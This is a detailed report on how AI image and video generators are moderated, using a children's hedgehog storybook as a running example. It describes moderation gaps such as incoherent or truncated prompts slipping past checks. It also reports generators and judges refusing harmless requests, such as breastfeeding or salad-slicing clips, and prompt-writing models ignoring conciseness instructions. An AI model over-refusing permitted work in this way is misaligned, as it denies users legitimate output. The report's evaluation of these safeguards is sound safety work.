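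### Why the input check passes them

Input checks test whether prompts contain forbidden subjects, not whether they are confusing, so a check can work as intended and still let through a prompt that no generator can use properly. For example, a prompt that repeats "a small brown hedgehog" seven times contains nothing forbidden, and neither does a prompt about bravery.

Simonen and colleagues confirmed part of this, since their unrecognisable prompts passed Midjourney's checks. They didn't test other services, but few of those probably refuse such text. People type single words, invented names and lines of poetry into image generators every day, so a service that blocked every vague prompt would refuse many harmless requests.

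Strange text, such as a looping prompt, is unlike the normal requests that presumably make up most of a classifier's training examples, so the classifier's score may also be a poor guide to what the generator will draw. A low score could mean that the prompt is safe, or only that it contains none of the patterns the classifier learned to flag. A language model used as a check could recognise that the text makes no sense, but it would usually need an instruction to refuse it for that reason. Both points are inferences, because the large services don't publish how their checks score incoherent text.

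Truncation can create another gap when the moderation check covers the whole prompt but the generator uses only the first 77 tokens, because the image is then produced from a different text than the one that was checked.

### One page from prompt to picture

Suppose that on one page of the hedgehog book, Pip's mother calls "Pip!" six times and then finds Pip on the kitchen floor, covered in jam and laughing. The module should drop the calls, since a picture can't show them, but it keeps all seven mentions of the name. The next step replaces each mention with the description. The resulting prompt repeats "a small brown hedgehog in a blue scarf" seven times, followed by "lying on the kitchen floor, red splashes on his chest, a spilled jar of strawberry jam, laughing".

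Each copy of the description takes about nine tokens with its comma, so the seven copies use about 63. The words up to "chest" take another 12 or so. The start and end markers bring the total to about 77, the limit for an encoder like CLIP, which cuts off the text about the jam and the laughter.

| Stage | What happens to the page | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-writing module | It pastes the description seven times | Inferred from how Xu and colleagues replace names |
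| Input check | It finds a hedgehog and some jam, and passes the prompt | Inferred; Midjourney passed other odd prompts |
| Text encoder | It ignores everything after "chest" | Known limit of CLIP; token count approximate |
| Generator | It draws a hedgehog on the floor with red on his chest, perhaps with several copies of him | Inferred |
| Output check | It may pass the picture, because a little red on a cartoon animal breaks few policies | Inferred |

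The child hears a funny story about jam but sees a picture in which Pip appears to be hurt. Every word the module wrote was harmless, and the prompt explained the red splashes.

An encoder that fits a thousand tokens would keep the jam, so this failure is mostly a risk with older generators. A newer generator might still draw seven hedgehogs. Removing the repeated descriptions before sending the prompt would avoid both problems.

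### The rate that nobody has measured

No published study appears to report how often repetitive or incoherent prompts produce inappropriate content despite moderation. Leng and colleagues come closest by counting damaged pictures, but they didn't report how many of those from harmless prompts were inappropriate.

How much faulty prompts add to the overall residual rate depends on how many prompts are faulty, how many of their pictures are inappropriate, and how many of those the output check misses. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of the module's prompts are faulty, 2% of the resulting pictures are inappropriate, and the check misses 20% of those. The residual rate for faulty prompts would be 0.4%, but they would add only 0.004 percentage points to the rate for all requests, or one picture in 25,000. If a cheaper module got stuck in loops ten times as often, they would add one in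 2,500, even with the same generator and checks.

A developer can measure the first number easily, because a program can count repeated phrases in stored prompts without generating anything. The second is harder to measure because people have to look at the pictures.

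## What checks on the finished picture catch and miss

How many inappropriate pictures an output check misses depends on how it classifies images. The large services publish little about this, but researchers have tested many of the tools that developers can buy or download. The better ones catch most nudity or gore. They miss much more when the harm depends on what a scene means, and they aren't designed to detect anatomical errors, such as a hedgehog with five legs.

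### Scores and thresholds

An image classifier works much like the prompt classifiers that services use before generation. It gives a picture one score for each category it has learned, such as 0.03 for sexual content and 0.62 for violence, and the service blocks the picture if any score is above the threshold. The classifier can't score anything outside those categories. In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran NudeNet, a nudity detector, on six sets of unsafe pictures. NudeNet got every picture wrong in five of the sets, because they showed things like guns and cigarettes.

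The checker that often accompanies Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to measure how close a picture is to a fixed list of unsafe concepts (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *OVERT*). Most of these concepts are sexual. With the checker on, Stable Diffusion 3.5 withheld only 1.5% of the pictures generated from deliberately violent prompts.

The threshold matters as much as the classifier. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 storybook pictures, of which 20 are too violent for small children. These invented results show what three thresholds might do.

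| Block scores above | Violent pictures caught | Violent pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches five more violent pictures and blocks 90 more harmless ones. A storybook publisher that can easily redraw a page might accept that, but a company illustrating history textbooks probably wouldn't.

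A lower threshold helps only if the violent pictures tend to have higher scores than the harmless ones. Researchers measure this with AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful picture scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. If a tool has low recall but an AUC-ROC of 0.95, its threshold is probably too high. If the AUC-ROC is 0.5, no threshold will make the tool useful.

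### Judges that read a policy

A vision-language judge is a language model that takes a picture and a written policy and returns a written verdict, often with an explanation. A developer can still apply a threshold by using the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score. As with prompt checks, a new rule needs only a line of text, so a storybook publisher could add "no lifelike predators with bared teeth" and test it the same day.

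General models used to be slow at checking pictures. In tests by Xu, Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o took about 5 seconds per picture. SafeVision, a smaller model they built for the task, took 0.3 seconds with an explanation and 0.07 seconds with only a label. It averaged 84% accuracy on four multi-category test sets, against 74% for GPT-4o. Its lead ranged from 15.5 percentage points on the researchers' own set to 1.1 points on UnsafeBench, which others made. Some of the researchers also work at Virtue AI, which sells AI safety tools, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

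Other judges take longer but check more thoroughly. VModA, which Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *VMODA*, sharpens the picture, enlarges its details, and checks the whole picture and each detail in turn. If it finds nothing wrong, it describes the objects, then what they are doing, then what the scene might imply, and checks each description against the rules. A violation at any stage fails the picture.

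The difference was largest on 300 frames from videos of school bullying. Microsoft's commercial tool recognised 6% of them, Amazon's 27% and Sightengine's 41%, though all three had done well on pornography. VModA recognised 95% when it used GPT-4o. Bullying is harder to detect because it requires working out who is doing what to whom, and a shove in a playground may involve no weapon, blood or nudity. However, every frame showed bullying, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore did not measure false alarms, which VModA's strict rule probably makes more common.

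The method also takes a lot of computation. VModA collects ten answers to each question about the picture and uses another language model to combine them. A harmless picture with four enlarged details would need 50 answers before the descriptions began. At 5 seconds each, one after another, those answers would take more than four minutes for one page.

Bao and colleagues found that vision-language models sometimes refuse to assess a picture because their safety training leads them to avoid inappropriate material. The repeated questions are partly a remedy for these refusals. If an application treats a missing verdict as a pass, it will let through some of the pictures that most needed checking.

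### Three tools and 1,500 labelled pictures

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They used a language model to turn captions from news photographs into five kinds of harmful prompts, then ran the prompts through five open image generators with their outside filters switched off. Three were standard models (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev), and two were community versions (AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL), which their makers advertise as able to produce explicit content.

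Eight people labelled 1,500 of the pictures, 250 for each kind of harmful prompt and 250 for the original captions. Each picture received at least four votes of safe, mild, moderate or extreme, and anything above safe counted as harmful. The gore prompts produced violent pictures 89.2% of the time. The other harmful prompts produced the intended harm less often: 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm.

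Giakoumoglou and colleagues then ran three moderation tools on the same pictures: Google's open model ShieldGemma, OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Rekognition. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Category | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.0% / 20.1% | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% |
| Violence and gore | 59.3% / 37.2% | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% |
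| Self-harm | 9.4% / 58.5% | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% |
| Hate speech | 22.4% / 56.0% | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% |
| Stereotypes | 9.9% / 31.7% | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% |

OpenAI's tool was nearly always right when it flagged sexual content, violence or self-harm, but it missed many harmful pictures. The self-harm percentages are consistent with the tool flagging 15 pictures, 14 of them harmful, and missing another 80 harmful ones. Its AUC-ROC was 0.95 for self-harm and 0.92 for sexual content, which means that harmful pictures usually scored higher than harmless ones, but many did not score above the 0.5 threshold. A developer could catch many more of them by lowering the threshold.

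For stereotypes, all three tools had an AUC-ROC between 0.46 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't help. This is partly because neither OpenAI's tool nor ShieldGemma has a category for stereotypes or hate speech. The researchers used the highest score from any category instead, which favored the tools but couldn't make up for the missing category. ShieldGemma does have a category for sexual content, but its scores there were no better than chance.

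The labels for hate speech and stereotypes are also less certain. The annotators agreed closely on violence and sexual content but less closely on these two categories, and all eight had a Greek cultural background.

Some of the missed pictures were only mildly harmful. When the researchers counted mild pictures as safe, the recall of OpenAI's tool rose from 30% to 44% for sexual content and from 69% to 78% for violence. A service for adults might use the higher figures, but the lower ones are more relevant to a picture book because even a mildly violent or suggestive picture is unfit for a four-year-old.

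### Pictures from ordinary captions

Nobody had asked for anything harmful in the 250 pictures generated from unaltered news captions, but annotators found sexual content in 0.8% of them, violence in 0.4%, stereotypes in 3.2% and hate speech in 2.0%. They found no self-harm and rated none of the pictures extreme.

These percentages correspond to two sexual pictures, one violent picture, eight with stereotypes and five with hate speech. (A breakdown by generator in the same study implies three sexual pictures instead of two.) With so few cases, the true rate of sexual content could be from about 0.1% to 2.9%. Still, human-labeled rates for harmless prompts are rare. The roughly 1% that Friedrich and colleagues found for safe prompts, for example, came from an automated judge.

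News captions often concern wars, crimes and politicians, so prompts about milder subjects would probably produce fewer harmful pictures. The pictures also hadn't been through an output check, which would have removed some of the harmful ones.

The captions also give a real example of precision falling when harmful pictures are rare. About a third of the 1,500 pictures were violent, so a tool could flag many pictures and usually be right. In a larger set of pictures from ordinary captions, Rekognition flagged 1.4% to 2.3% for violence, depending on the generator. If only 0.4% of those pictures were violent, on average at least three out of four flags were wrong, although Rekognition's precision was 93.7% in the main test. The 0.4% figure is based on a single picture, so the real share of wrong flags could be much lower.

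### When the characters are animals

Safety tools are trained mostly on pictures of people, which makes them less suited to checking the pictures in a book about a hedgehog. To study this problem, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 4,370 hateful pictures they had collected from image generators for *AnimalFarm*. In these pictures, cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu dolls take the place of people.

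GPT-5.5 recognised 73.9% of the pictures as hateful and Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7%. The other three detectors recognised between 28.0% and 57.0%, and all five missed one picture in ten. OpenAI's Moderation API and Rekognition were excluded from this test because they had flagged none of 30 hateful pictures of human figures in a simpler one.

Replacing a person with an animal seems to matter in itself. In one matched pair, the classifier Q16 gave the picture of a person a hate score of 0.734 and the same scene with a cat 0.342. Chu and colleagues chose such pairs to illustrate failures, so the pairs don't show how often this happens. The annotators had also studied the human versions before labelling the animal ones, and someone who hadn't might also miss that some of the animal pictures are hateful.

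One remedy needed no new training. A model described the picture, a second step rewrote the description with people in place of the animals, and a third step judged the rewritten text. This caught 92.7% of the hateful pictures in a test set and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. A small model the researchers trained for the task caught 97.2%, but its published scores imply about 50 false alarms on the same harmless pictures. In a storybook application, where hateful pictures are extremely rare, the method with fewer false alarms would probably be better.

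The audit covered only hate. Nobody appears to have tested whether safety tools also rate a wounded animal as less serious than a wounded person. If they do, rewriting the description to replace the animal with a person might help as well. "A small child lying on a country lane at dusk in front of a car" sounds much more alarming than the same sentence about a hedgehog.

### Pictures that make no sense

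A safety classifier should not flag a picture just because a hedgehog has five legs or a bed melts into the floor. The automated judge that Leng and colleagues used therefore correctly marked damaged pictures as safe, but finding incoherent pictures requires a different kind of check.

The cheapest is a text-image similarity score. If u is the list of numbers that a model such as CLIP produces for the picture, and v is its list for the prompt, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

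similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A higher score means a closer match. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and needs no language model. But the comparison produces only one number, so a picture with a hedgehog, a mole and a blue scarf may score well even if the mole is wearing the scarf. CLIP's limit of 77 tokens applies here too, so on the page where Pip is covered in jam, the score would leave out the same words that the generator had left out, and the picture without the jam would look like a good match.

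*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared text-image scores with the ratings of people from 64 countries, who judged generated pictures of foods, clothes, buildings and other things from their own country. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated, no score's agreement with the raters was higher than 0.45. When a generator received only the name "banku", a dumpling from Ghana, it drew a bank. With more information it drew a dumpling, but a Ghanaian rater thought that it looked like any other dumpling. Many of the subjects in the study are rare in training data, and the scores may be more reliable for common ones such as hedgehogs.

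Question-based checks are more precise. A language model turns the prompt into questions such as "Is there a hedgehog?", "Is its scarf blue?" and "Is it in bed?", and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. On the jam page, a check based on the full prompt would include a question about whether there was a spilled jar of jam, and the answer would reveal the problem. Checking eight details one question at a time might take two or three seconds with a small, fast model and 40 seconds at GPT-4o's old speed.

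The check is limited because its questions come from the prompt. Few people would write "with four legs" in a description of a hedgehog, so the check would have no question about the fifth leg. It would also miss a wound that the generator had added, because the prompt didn't mention one.

A vision-language judge can instead answer an open question, such as whether anything in the picture looks wrong. One answer per picture could then cover both the leg and the wound, but it is less clear how well this works. Rege and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score how well each picture matched its subject. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.37 to 0.41, only slightly better than the 0.31 to 0.35 of a plain similarity score. Bao and colleagues found that vision-language models tend to describe the general scene and overlook small details, which is why VModA enlarges those details. They were looking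 for harmful details, but a model could easily miss an extra leg too.

Developers sometimes use general quality scores for this purpose, but they are a poor substitute. Scores such as ImageReward and HPS predict how much people will like a picture as an illustration of its prompt. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also had their annotators rate how believable each picture was, including its anatomy and the plausibility of the scene. These ratings had almost no correlation with either score (−0.01 and −0.09). Part of the reason is that the annotators were judging whether a picture could pass for a photograph, and even a good cartoon would fail that test.

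### A good match can still be unfit

All of these checks except the open question give a picture a higher score for showing what the prompt describes, so a horrible picture gets a high score when the prompt describes something horrible. In the Giakoumoglou study, ImageReward scores were higher for gore than for ordinary captions with all five generators. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average was 0.93 for gore and 0.65 for ordinary captions.

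The same thing can happen with a harmless prompt. A lifelike fox with wet, bared teeth closely matches "a fox watching from the trees", and the hedgehog on the country lane matches its prompt in every detail. Both would get a high similarity score, a question-based check would find nothing missing, and a safety classifier would flag neither as a policy violation.

A match between the picture and the prompt also means little when the prompt is wrong. If the prompt-writing module gets the story wrong, the generator may draw the mistake perfectly. Comparing the picture with the page of the story would be better than comparing it with the prompt, although the judge would then have to allow for details on the page that a picture can't show.

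The picture must also be fit for the child. A judge given the story may pass a picture too easily, because in the story the hedgehog escapes from the car and the red splashes are jam. The child may look at the picture before hearing any of this. An application could therefore check separately whether the picture fits the page and whether it would frighten a four-year-old who had seen nothing else. None of the studies here tested this approach, but it would make either type of mistake easier to trace than a single overall score would.

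### Harmless requests that get no picture

Stricter checks also refuse more harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues built a set of 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a scene in a video game. They ran a sample of these and a matching set of harmful prompts through five systems. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system refused it or drew something harmless.

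| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Systems that handled more harmful prompts safely generally refused more harmless ones too, though the tradeoff varied between systems. DALL·E 3, accessed through the API, refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX1.1 Pro and was still safer. Cheng and colleagues attribute its low refusal rate to a language model that reads the prompts.

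The FLUX figures are the most informative about output checks because FLUX replaced refused pictures with a black image after generating them. The researchers used its strictest setting, which a children's publisher might choose. In the violence category, it refused 97.0% of the harmful prompts but also 86.5% of the harmless ones. For illegal activities, it refused more of the harmless prompts (72.5%) than the harmful ones (58.4%).

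These rates are far higher than would occur in a storybook application. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse, and all five systems are now old. Some refusals may also have been correct, since the generator can draw something harmful from a harmless prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refused almost nothing, produced harmful images for 10.8% of these prompts, according to a panel of automated judges.

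Pictures of people are particularly hard to moderate. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tried 161 prompts about people on five models, and the services blocked 24% of the 805 attempts. Most blocks happened at the prompt stage, but sometimes the service drew the picture and then withheld it, as two models did for a person with severe acne and two for an obese person. Four of the five models refused to draw a breastfeeding baby, which would be a problem for a picture book about a new sister. All five drew a mafia boss. Each model got each prompt only once, so some of these results may be due to chance.

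DALL·E 3, which Riccio and colleagues used through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, was the most cautious of the five models. It interfered with 12 of the 13 prompts about politics, in some cases only by returning fewer pictures, while the other four models blocked none of them. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts (19%) in a collection connected with a study of queer artists. Prompts with the word "cop" were more likely to fail, and prompts with "officer" were more likely to pass.

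Newer systems still do this, though to varying degrees. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that Imagen 3 drew every prompt in the paper's set, while OpenAI's GPT-Image refused up to 20% in the worst categories, which included policing, immigration and politics. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), and for 44.0% of those about race. The benchmark is about stereotypes, so some refusals were reasonable, but the model also failed all three times on neutral requests, including one about how society generally sees Brahmin people. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

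When a check blocks a picture, a person can complain or try another service, but an automatic pipeline that makes picture books is more likely to replace the page with a scene that passes. If the checks block pictures of some bodies, religions and families more often than others, those people will gradually disappear from the books, and a parent who sees only the finished pages won't be able to tell.

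## What changes when the output is video

If the publisher of the hedgehog book animates it, each page will show a short clip instead of a still picture. According to Google's developer page *Gemini Omni Flash*, the Omni 1.1 Flash model makes clips of 3 to 10 seconds at 24 frames a second, so one page could contain up to 240 pictures. A video check therefore has to cover very brief images, any speech or other sound, and events whose meaning depends on the order of the frames.

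### Meaning that no single frame contains

The order of shots can change what a video depicts. For example, a clip might have two shots, one of a car driving along a lane and one of a character lying still in the lane. If the character comes first, he is asleep and about to be woken, but if the car comes first, it seems to have hit him. Both versions contain the same frames, so a check that scores each frame separately gives them the same result.

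McDowell says that in Runway's live video, a frame can seem fine on its own but be a problem in the context of the full clip. Runway therefore checks the whole video again before the user can download or share it.

Google's *Veo*, a technical report on the Veo 3 video generator, warns that exaggerated movements and gestures can reinforce biases in ways a still picture can't. It also treats harmful clips from harmless prompts as a separate risk from deliberate misuse. Its example is a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore, although many milder scenes would have matched the request.

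The words that accompany a clip can change its meaning too. Google gives the example of the text "image of a pig" paired with a video of a person from a marginalised group. Each is harmless separately, so Google's automated safety tests use a classifier that takes both as input. For the animated book, this would mean checking each clip together with the story text beside it.

Sound needs its own check because the pictures may show no sign of a problem. A cheerful clip of Pip in the kitchen is unfit for a small child if someone swears or screams off screen. A transcript would include the swearing but might omit the scream, since transcripts mostly record words.

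### How many frames to check

Checking every frame takes a lot of computation, so a service may check only a sample. Suppose it checks one frame every T seconds, and something inappropriate appears at a random moment and stays on screen for d seconds. The chance that at least one checked frame shows it is

d / T

or 1 if d is longer than T. If the service checks a frame every two seconds, an image that lasts half a second has a 0.5 / 2 = 25% chance of being in the sample. The classifier can still miss it there. With a recall of 80%, the chance of catching it falls to 20%.

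Checking more frames catches more of these moments but also makes a false alarm more likely. The table shows both effects for a ten-second, 240-frame clip, assuming the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent.

| One frame checked every | Frames checked | Chance of sampling a half-second image | Harmless clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |
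| 1 second | 10 | 50% | 1.0% |
| half a second | 20 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 1/24 second (all frames) | 240 | 100% | 21% |

The last figure comes from 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰. At that rate, about three out of four books with six clips would lose at least one harmless clip. Longer clips would fail more often. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced that Google's newest video model can make 15-second clips, which would have 360 frames at the same frame rate. About 30% of harmless clips of that length would fail.

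In practice, the errors aren't independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A classifier that wrongly flags one frame will often flag the next few as well, so the same number of false alarms falls in fewer clips. The true share of harmless clips flagged would be somewhere between 0.1% and 21%. For the same reason, the classifier doesn't get 12 separate chances to catch an image that stays on screen for half a second, or 12 frames. If it misses a wound in one frame, it will probably miss it in the others.

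A service could ignore isolated flags and block a clip only if, say, three frames in a row fail. At 24 frames per second, three frames last an eighth of a second, so this rule would prevent many one-frame mistakes and still catch most things a child would have time to notice.

Sampling every half-second seems the best trade-off in the table, but it checks only one frame of an image that appears for half a second. Checking the same frames again doesn't help, because a finished clip doesn't change, so a second pass should use frames between the first ones.

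Live video allows even less time for checking. Runway's fast check takes just under half a second on average, and in the company's tests nudity sometimes appeared briefly before the stream stopped. McDowell reports that these cases came from borderline requests, and that the input check had already blocked the worst content. The storybook application does not need to stream its clips, so it can wait for the full check and avoid such glimpses.

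### The checks around Sora 2

OpenAI published error rates for its video checks when it released Sora 2 in September 2025. Classifiers first screened the prompt and any uploaded pictures. After generation, the system scanned the clip's frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. As with images, a reasoning model could then block the result.

The written description is probably the most useful of these when the order of events matters. A sentence such as "a car passes, then a hedgehog lies motionless on the road" records a sequence that no single frame shows. But a description that left out the car would make the clip seem peaceful. OpenAI did not publish how accurate the descriptions were.

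Sora 2 also adjusted its standards to the audience, unlike the filter settings for image developers. It used stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18, and OpenAI tried to keep the app's public feed suitable for teenagers whatever the viewer's age. The same method could support a stricter setting for small children, which would be useful because a clip that suits a 15-year-old can still frighten a four-year-old.

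To test the checks, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which lacked the usual training to refuse. It then measured how many unsafe clips the checks blocked and how many harmless ones they let through.

| Category | Unsafe clips blocked | Harmless clips passed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
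| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The first column of figures shows recall, the share of unsafe clips that the checks caught. The checks missed 4.9% of unsafe violent clips but only 0.3% of unsafe self-harm clips. The self-harm checks were also the most likely to block harmless content, at 5.4%. This pattern suggests a stricter threshold for self-harm, although some categories may simply be harder to classify than others.

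Like OpenAI's image tests, this one used adversarial prompts, so it doesn't show how often inappropriate content gets through in ordinary use. The harmless clips probably came from similar prompts and may have been unusually easy to mistake for violations. If the 3% false-alarm rate for violence did apply to the hedgehog book, about one book in six would lose at least one of its six clips.

### After Sora

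Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice now on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described an attempt to bring it back. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese outlet 智东西, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that makes video tools for film-makers and was co-founded by Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora project. They had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model itself. If it does, the figures above won't necessarily apply to the new product, because they measure the checks OpenAI ran around the generator.

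Google is still developing video generators, and its *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommends Gemini Omni Flash to developers as the default and Veo 3.1 for particular jobs, such as extending an existing scene. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) lists accidental harm, or failures "through benign use", as one of its two main areas of content safety. But the card describes the protection only as "advanced production filters", and the Veo 3 report says its measures reduced violations but gives no figures, so neither document allows a comparison with Sora 2. When the card came out in May, Google was also restricting the model's ability to change what people say in a video while it worked out how to offer this safely.

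Google gives developers more detail when a Veo filter blocks something. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* explains that an error message means the filters blocked the input, while fewer videos than requested means they blocked some of the output. Error messages can include a support code for one of 12 categories, such as violence, hate, vulgar content or children. Veo rejects requests to show children unless the developer has chosen a setting that allows people of all ages, and some projects also need Google's approval. A publisher could therefore animate Pip with the ordinary settings but get errors when the story introduced a little girl.

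An audio failure is hard to fix because none of the 12 categories is specific to sound, and a code doesn't identify the moment in the clip that caused the problem. The forum post *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives* describes an animated scene from a historical documentary, in which a man walks through a gate and reacts to what he sees in the street. Veo returned no video, only a message that the audio was the problem. The developer toned down the description of the crowd, then removed the crowd, and got the same message each time. A similar scene with people visible through a window worked on the first attempt.

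The developer suspected that the composition of the failed scene led the generator to add dialogue. That may be right, but the message listed "other processing issues" as well as safety filters as possible causes, so the failure may have been technical. The developer planned to discard the soundtrack anyway, but could not turn it off in the version of the API in use. Google didn't charge for the failed attempts, but they used up three of the account's ten requests for that day. An application that automatically retried every failed page could run out of requests before it finished a book.

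### Harmless prompts that a judge refused to assess

Vision-language models can check videos, as they do pictures, but they have to follow a story from a few frames. *Is Your World Simulator a Good Story Presenter?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind called StoryEval. It gave 11 video generators 423 short prompts, each with two to four events in order, and used GPT-4o to judge which events the clips showed. One prompt asked for a person to open a refrigerator, put an elephant in and close the door. Kling 1.5's clip showed someone opening and closing the door, but no elephant.

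Kling, the best of the 11 generators, completed only 40.1% of the events on average. Current generators are probably much better, but a missing event can make a video unsafe as well as inaccurate. If Pip is supposed to fall into a pond and climb out again, a clip that leaves out the climb shows him drowning.

GPT-4o received between 4 and 32 frames from each clip, which meant about three a second for Kling's ten-second clips. Wang and colleagues removed some prompts because GPT-4o's answers disagreed with people's, including some with fast movements or subtle changes. They also removed prompts in which a smile or tears counted as an event, because GPT-4o blurred human faces and couldn't judge expressions, such as whether a child was laughing or crying.

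The judge also tended to score unclear clips too high. Wang and colleagues therefore asked it about each clip three times and counted an event as complete only if all three answers said so. With this rule, the average gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 when they averaged the three answers. A safety check could use the same rule and pass a clip only if the judge rated it safe every time.

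GPT-4o sometimes refused to assess a video. When the prompt described a chef slicing vegetables and tossing them into a salad, some generators drew the knife and the chef's hands passing through each other, and GPT-4o refused, apparently because the result looked like self-harm. Other refusals concerned violence or sexual content. Wang and colleagues had checked by hand that the prompts were safe, and at least one commercial generator made a safe clip from each prompt.

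They think this happened because GPT-4o mistook distorted objects and movements for something dangerous. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have compared refusal rates for distorted and undistorted clips made from the same prompt.

The published figures offer some indirect support. ModelScope, an early generator, received no verdict for 7.8% of the prompts, and its clips were the least steady of the eight generators with a steadiness score. Most of the others were below 2%. But the rates don't always follow steadiness. Kling was at 1.7%, although an earlier version had the highest steadiness score, and the less steady Open-Sora 1.2 was at 0%. This may be partly because the figures also include prompts for which the generator refused to make a clip. The rates would have been higher if Wang and colleagues had not first removed the prompts that most often left GPT-4o without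 an answer.

Wang and colleagues note that people may disagree with GPT-4o's rating of these clips as unsafe. For a picture book, though, that rating may have been right. A clip of a knife sliding through a cook's fingers could upset a four-year-old, even if the prompt was about salad.

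## Rules for the module that writes the prompts

The publisher of the hedgehog book controls its own prompt-writing module, though it can't retrain the generator or do much about the service's filters. It can give the module written rules about what a prompt must contain. It can also put an ordinary program between the module and the service to block prompts that break the rules.

The program is necessary because language models don't follow written rules reliably. Xu and colleagues report that the models often write elaborate prompts "even when explicitly instructed to keep prompts concise". This may have hurt the sound effects in the researchers' storybook videos. Human raters rated the match between sound and story 2.53 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for the simpler method without the prompt-writing steps.

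### How DALL·E 3 rewrote requests

ChatGPT already followed such rules when it wrote prompts for DALL·E 3 in 2023. According to OpenAI, it removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in general terms and added details about people. For example, it changed a request for LeBron James as a jockey to one for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this a stealth moderation system because it could quietly correct an unintended violation instead of refusing the request, as a filter would have.

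OpenAI tested the system on 500 machine-written prompts that asked for public figures. One appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's. But OpenAI had also added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a check on the finished picture, so the test can't isolate the effect of rewriting. Refusals stopped most of another 500 harder prompts, which came from early users. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused another 29.0%, while about 0.7% still led to a picture of a public figure.

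Rewriting also caused mistakes. Rewriting a scene about tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. In another test, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. A module that adds details therefore needs limits on which details it can add and what it can add them to.

### Fixed fields and one scene

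Most of the other rules are easier to enforce if the module fills in a form instead of writing free text. *Audit & Repair* (2025) describes a system for keeping story pictures consistent. The system gives each character a name, a description and a category, and each page an image prompt and a location. A typical image prompt is just "Eli holding a parchment map, Zephyr peering over." A program can reject a form with a missing or overlong field, and it can paste in each character's description exactly once. Fields are useful mainly because a program can easily check an entry called "time of day" but has trouble finding it in a paragraph.

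The form should allow only one moment. A sentence such as "Pip hid under the bed and then waved from the window" describes two pictures, and a generator may draw two hedgehogs or mix the poses. *ViMax* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns ideas or whole novels into videos. In its test stories, every shot has a static description of its first frame and a separate description of the movement that follows. *One Sentence, One Drama* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates them in the same way for short dramas. For a still picture, the program can allow one short action per character and reject words like "then", "until" and "afterwards".

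Planning each shot as a picture makes the descriptions more usable. When Huang and colleagues replaced the module that plans the shots with a program that only cut the screenplay into pieces, an automated judge's score for visual detail fell from 4.94 to 3.10 out of 5. They didn't test whether planning also made the pictures safer.

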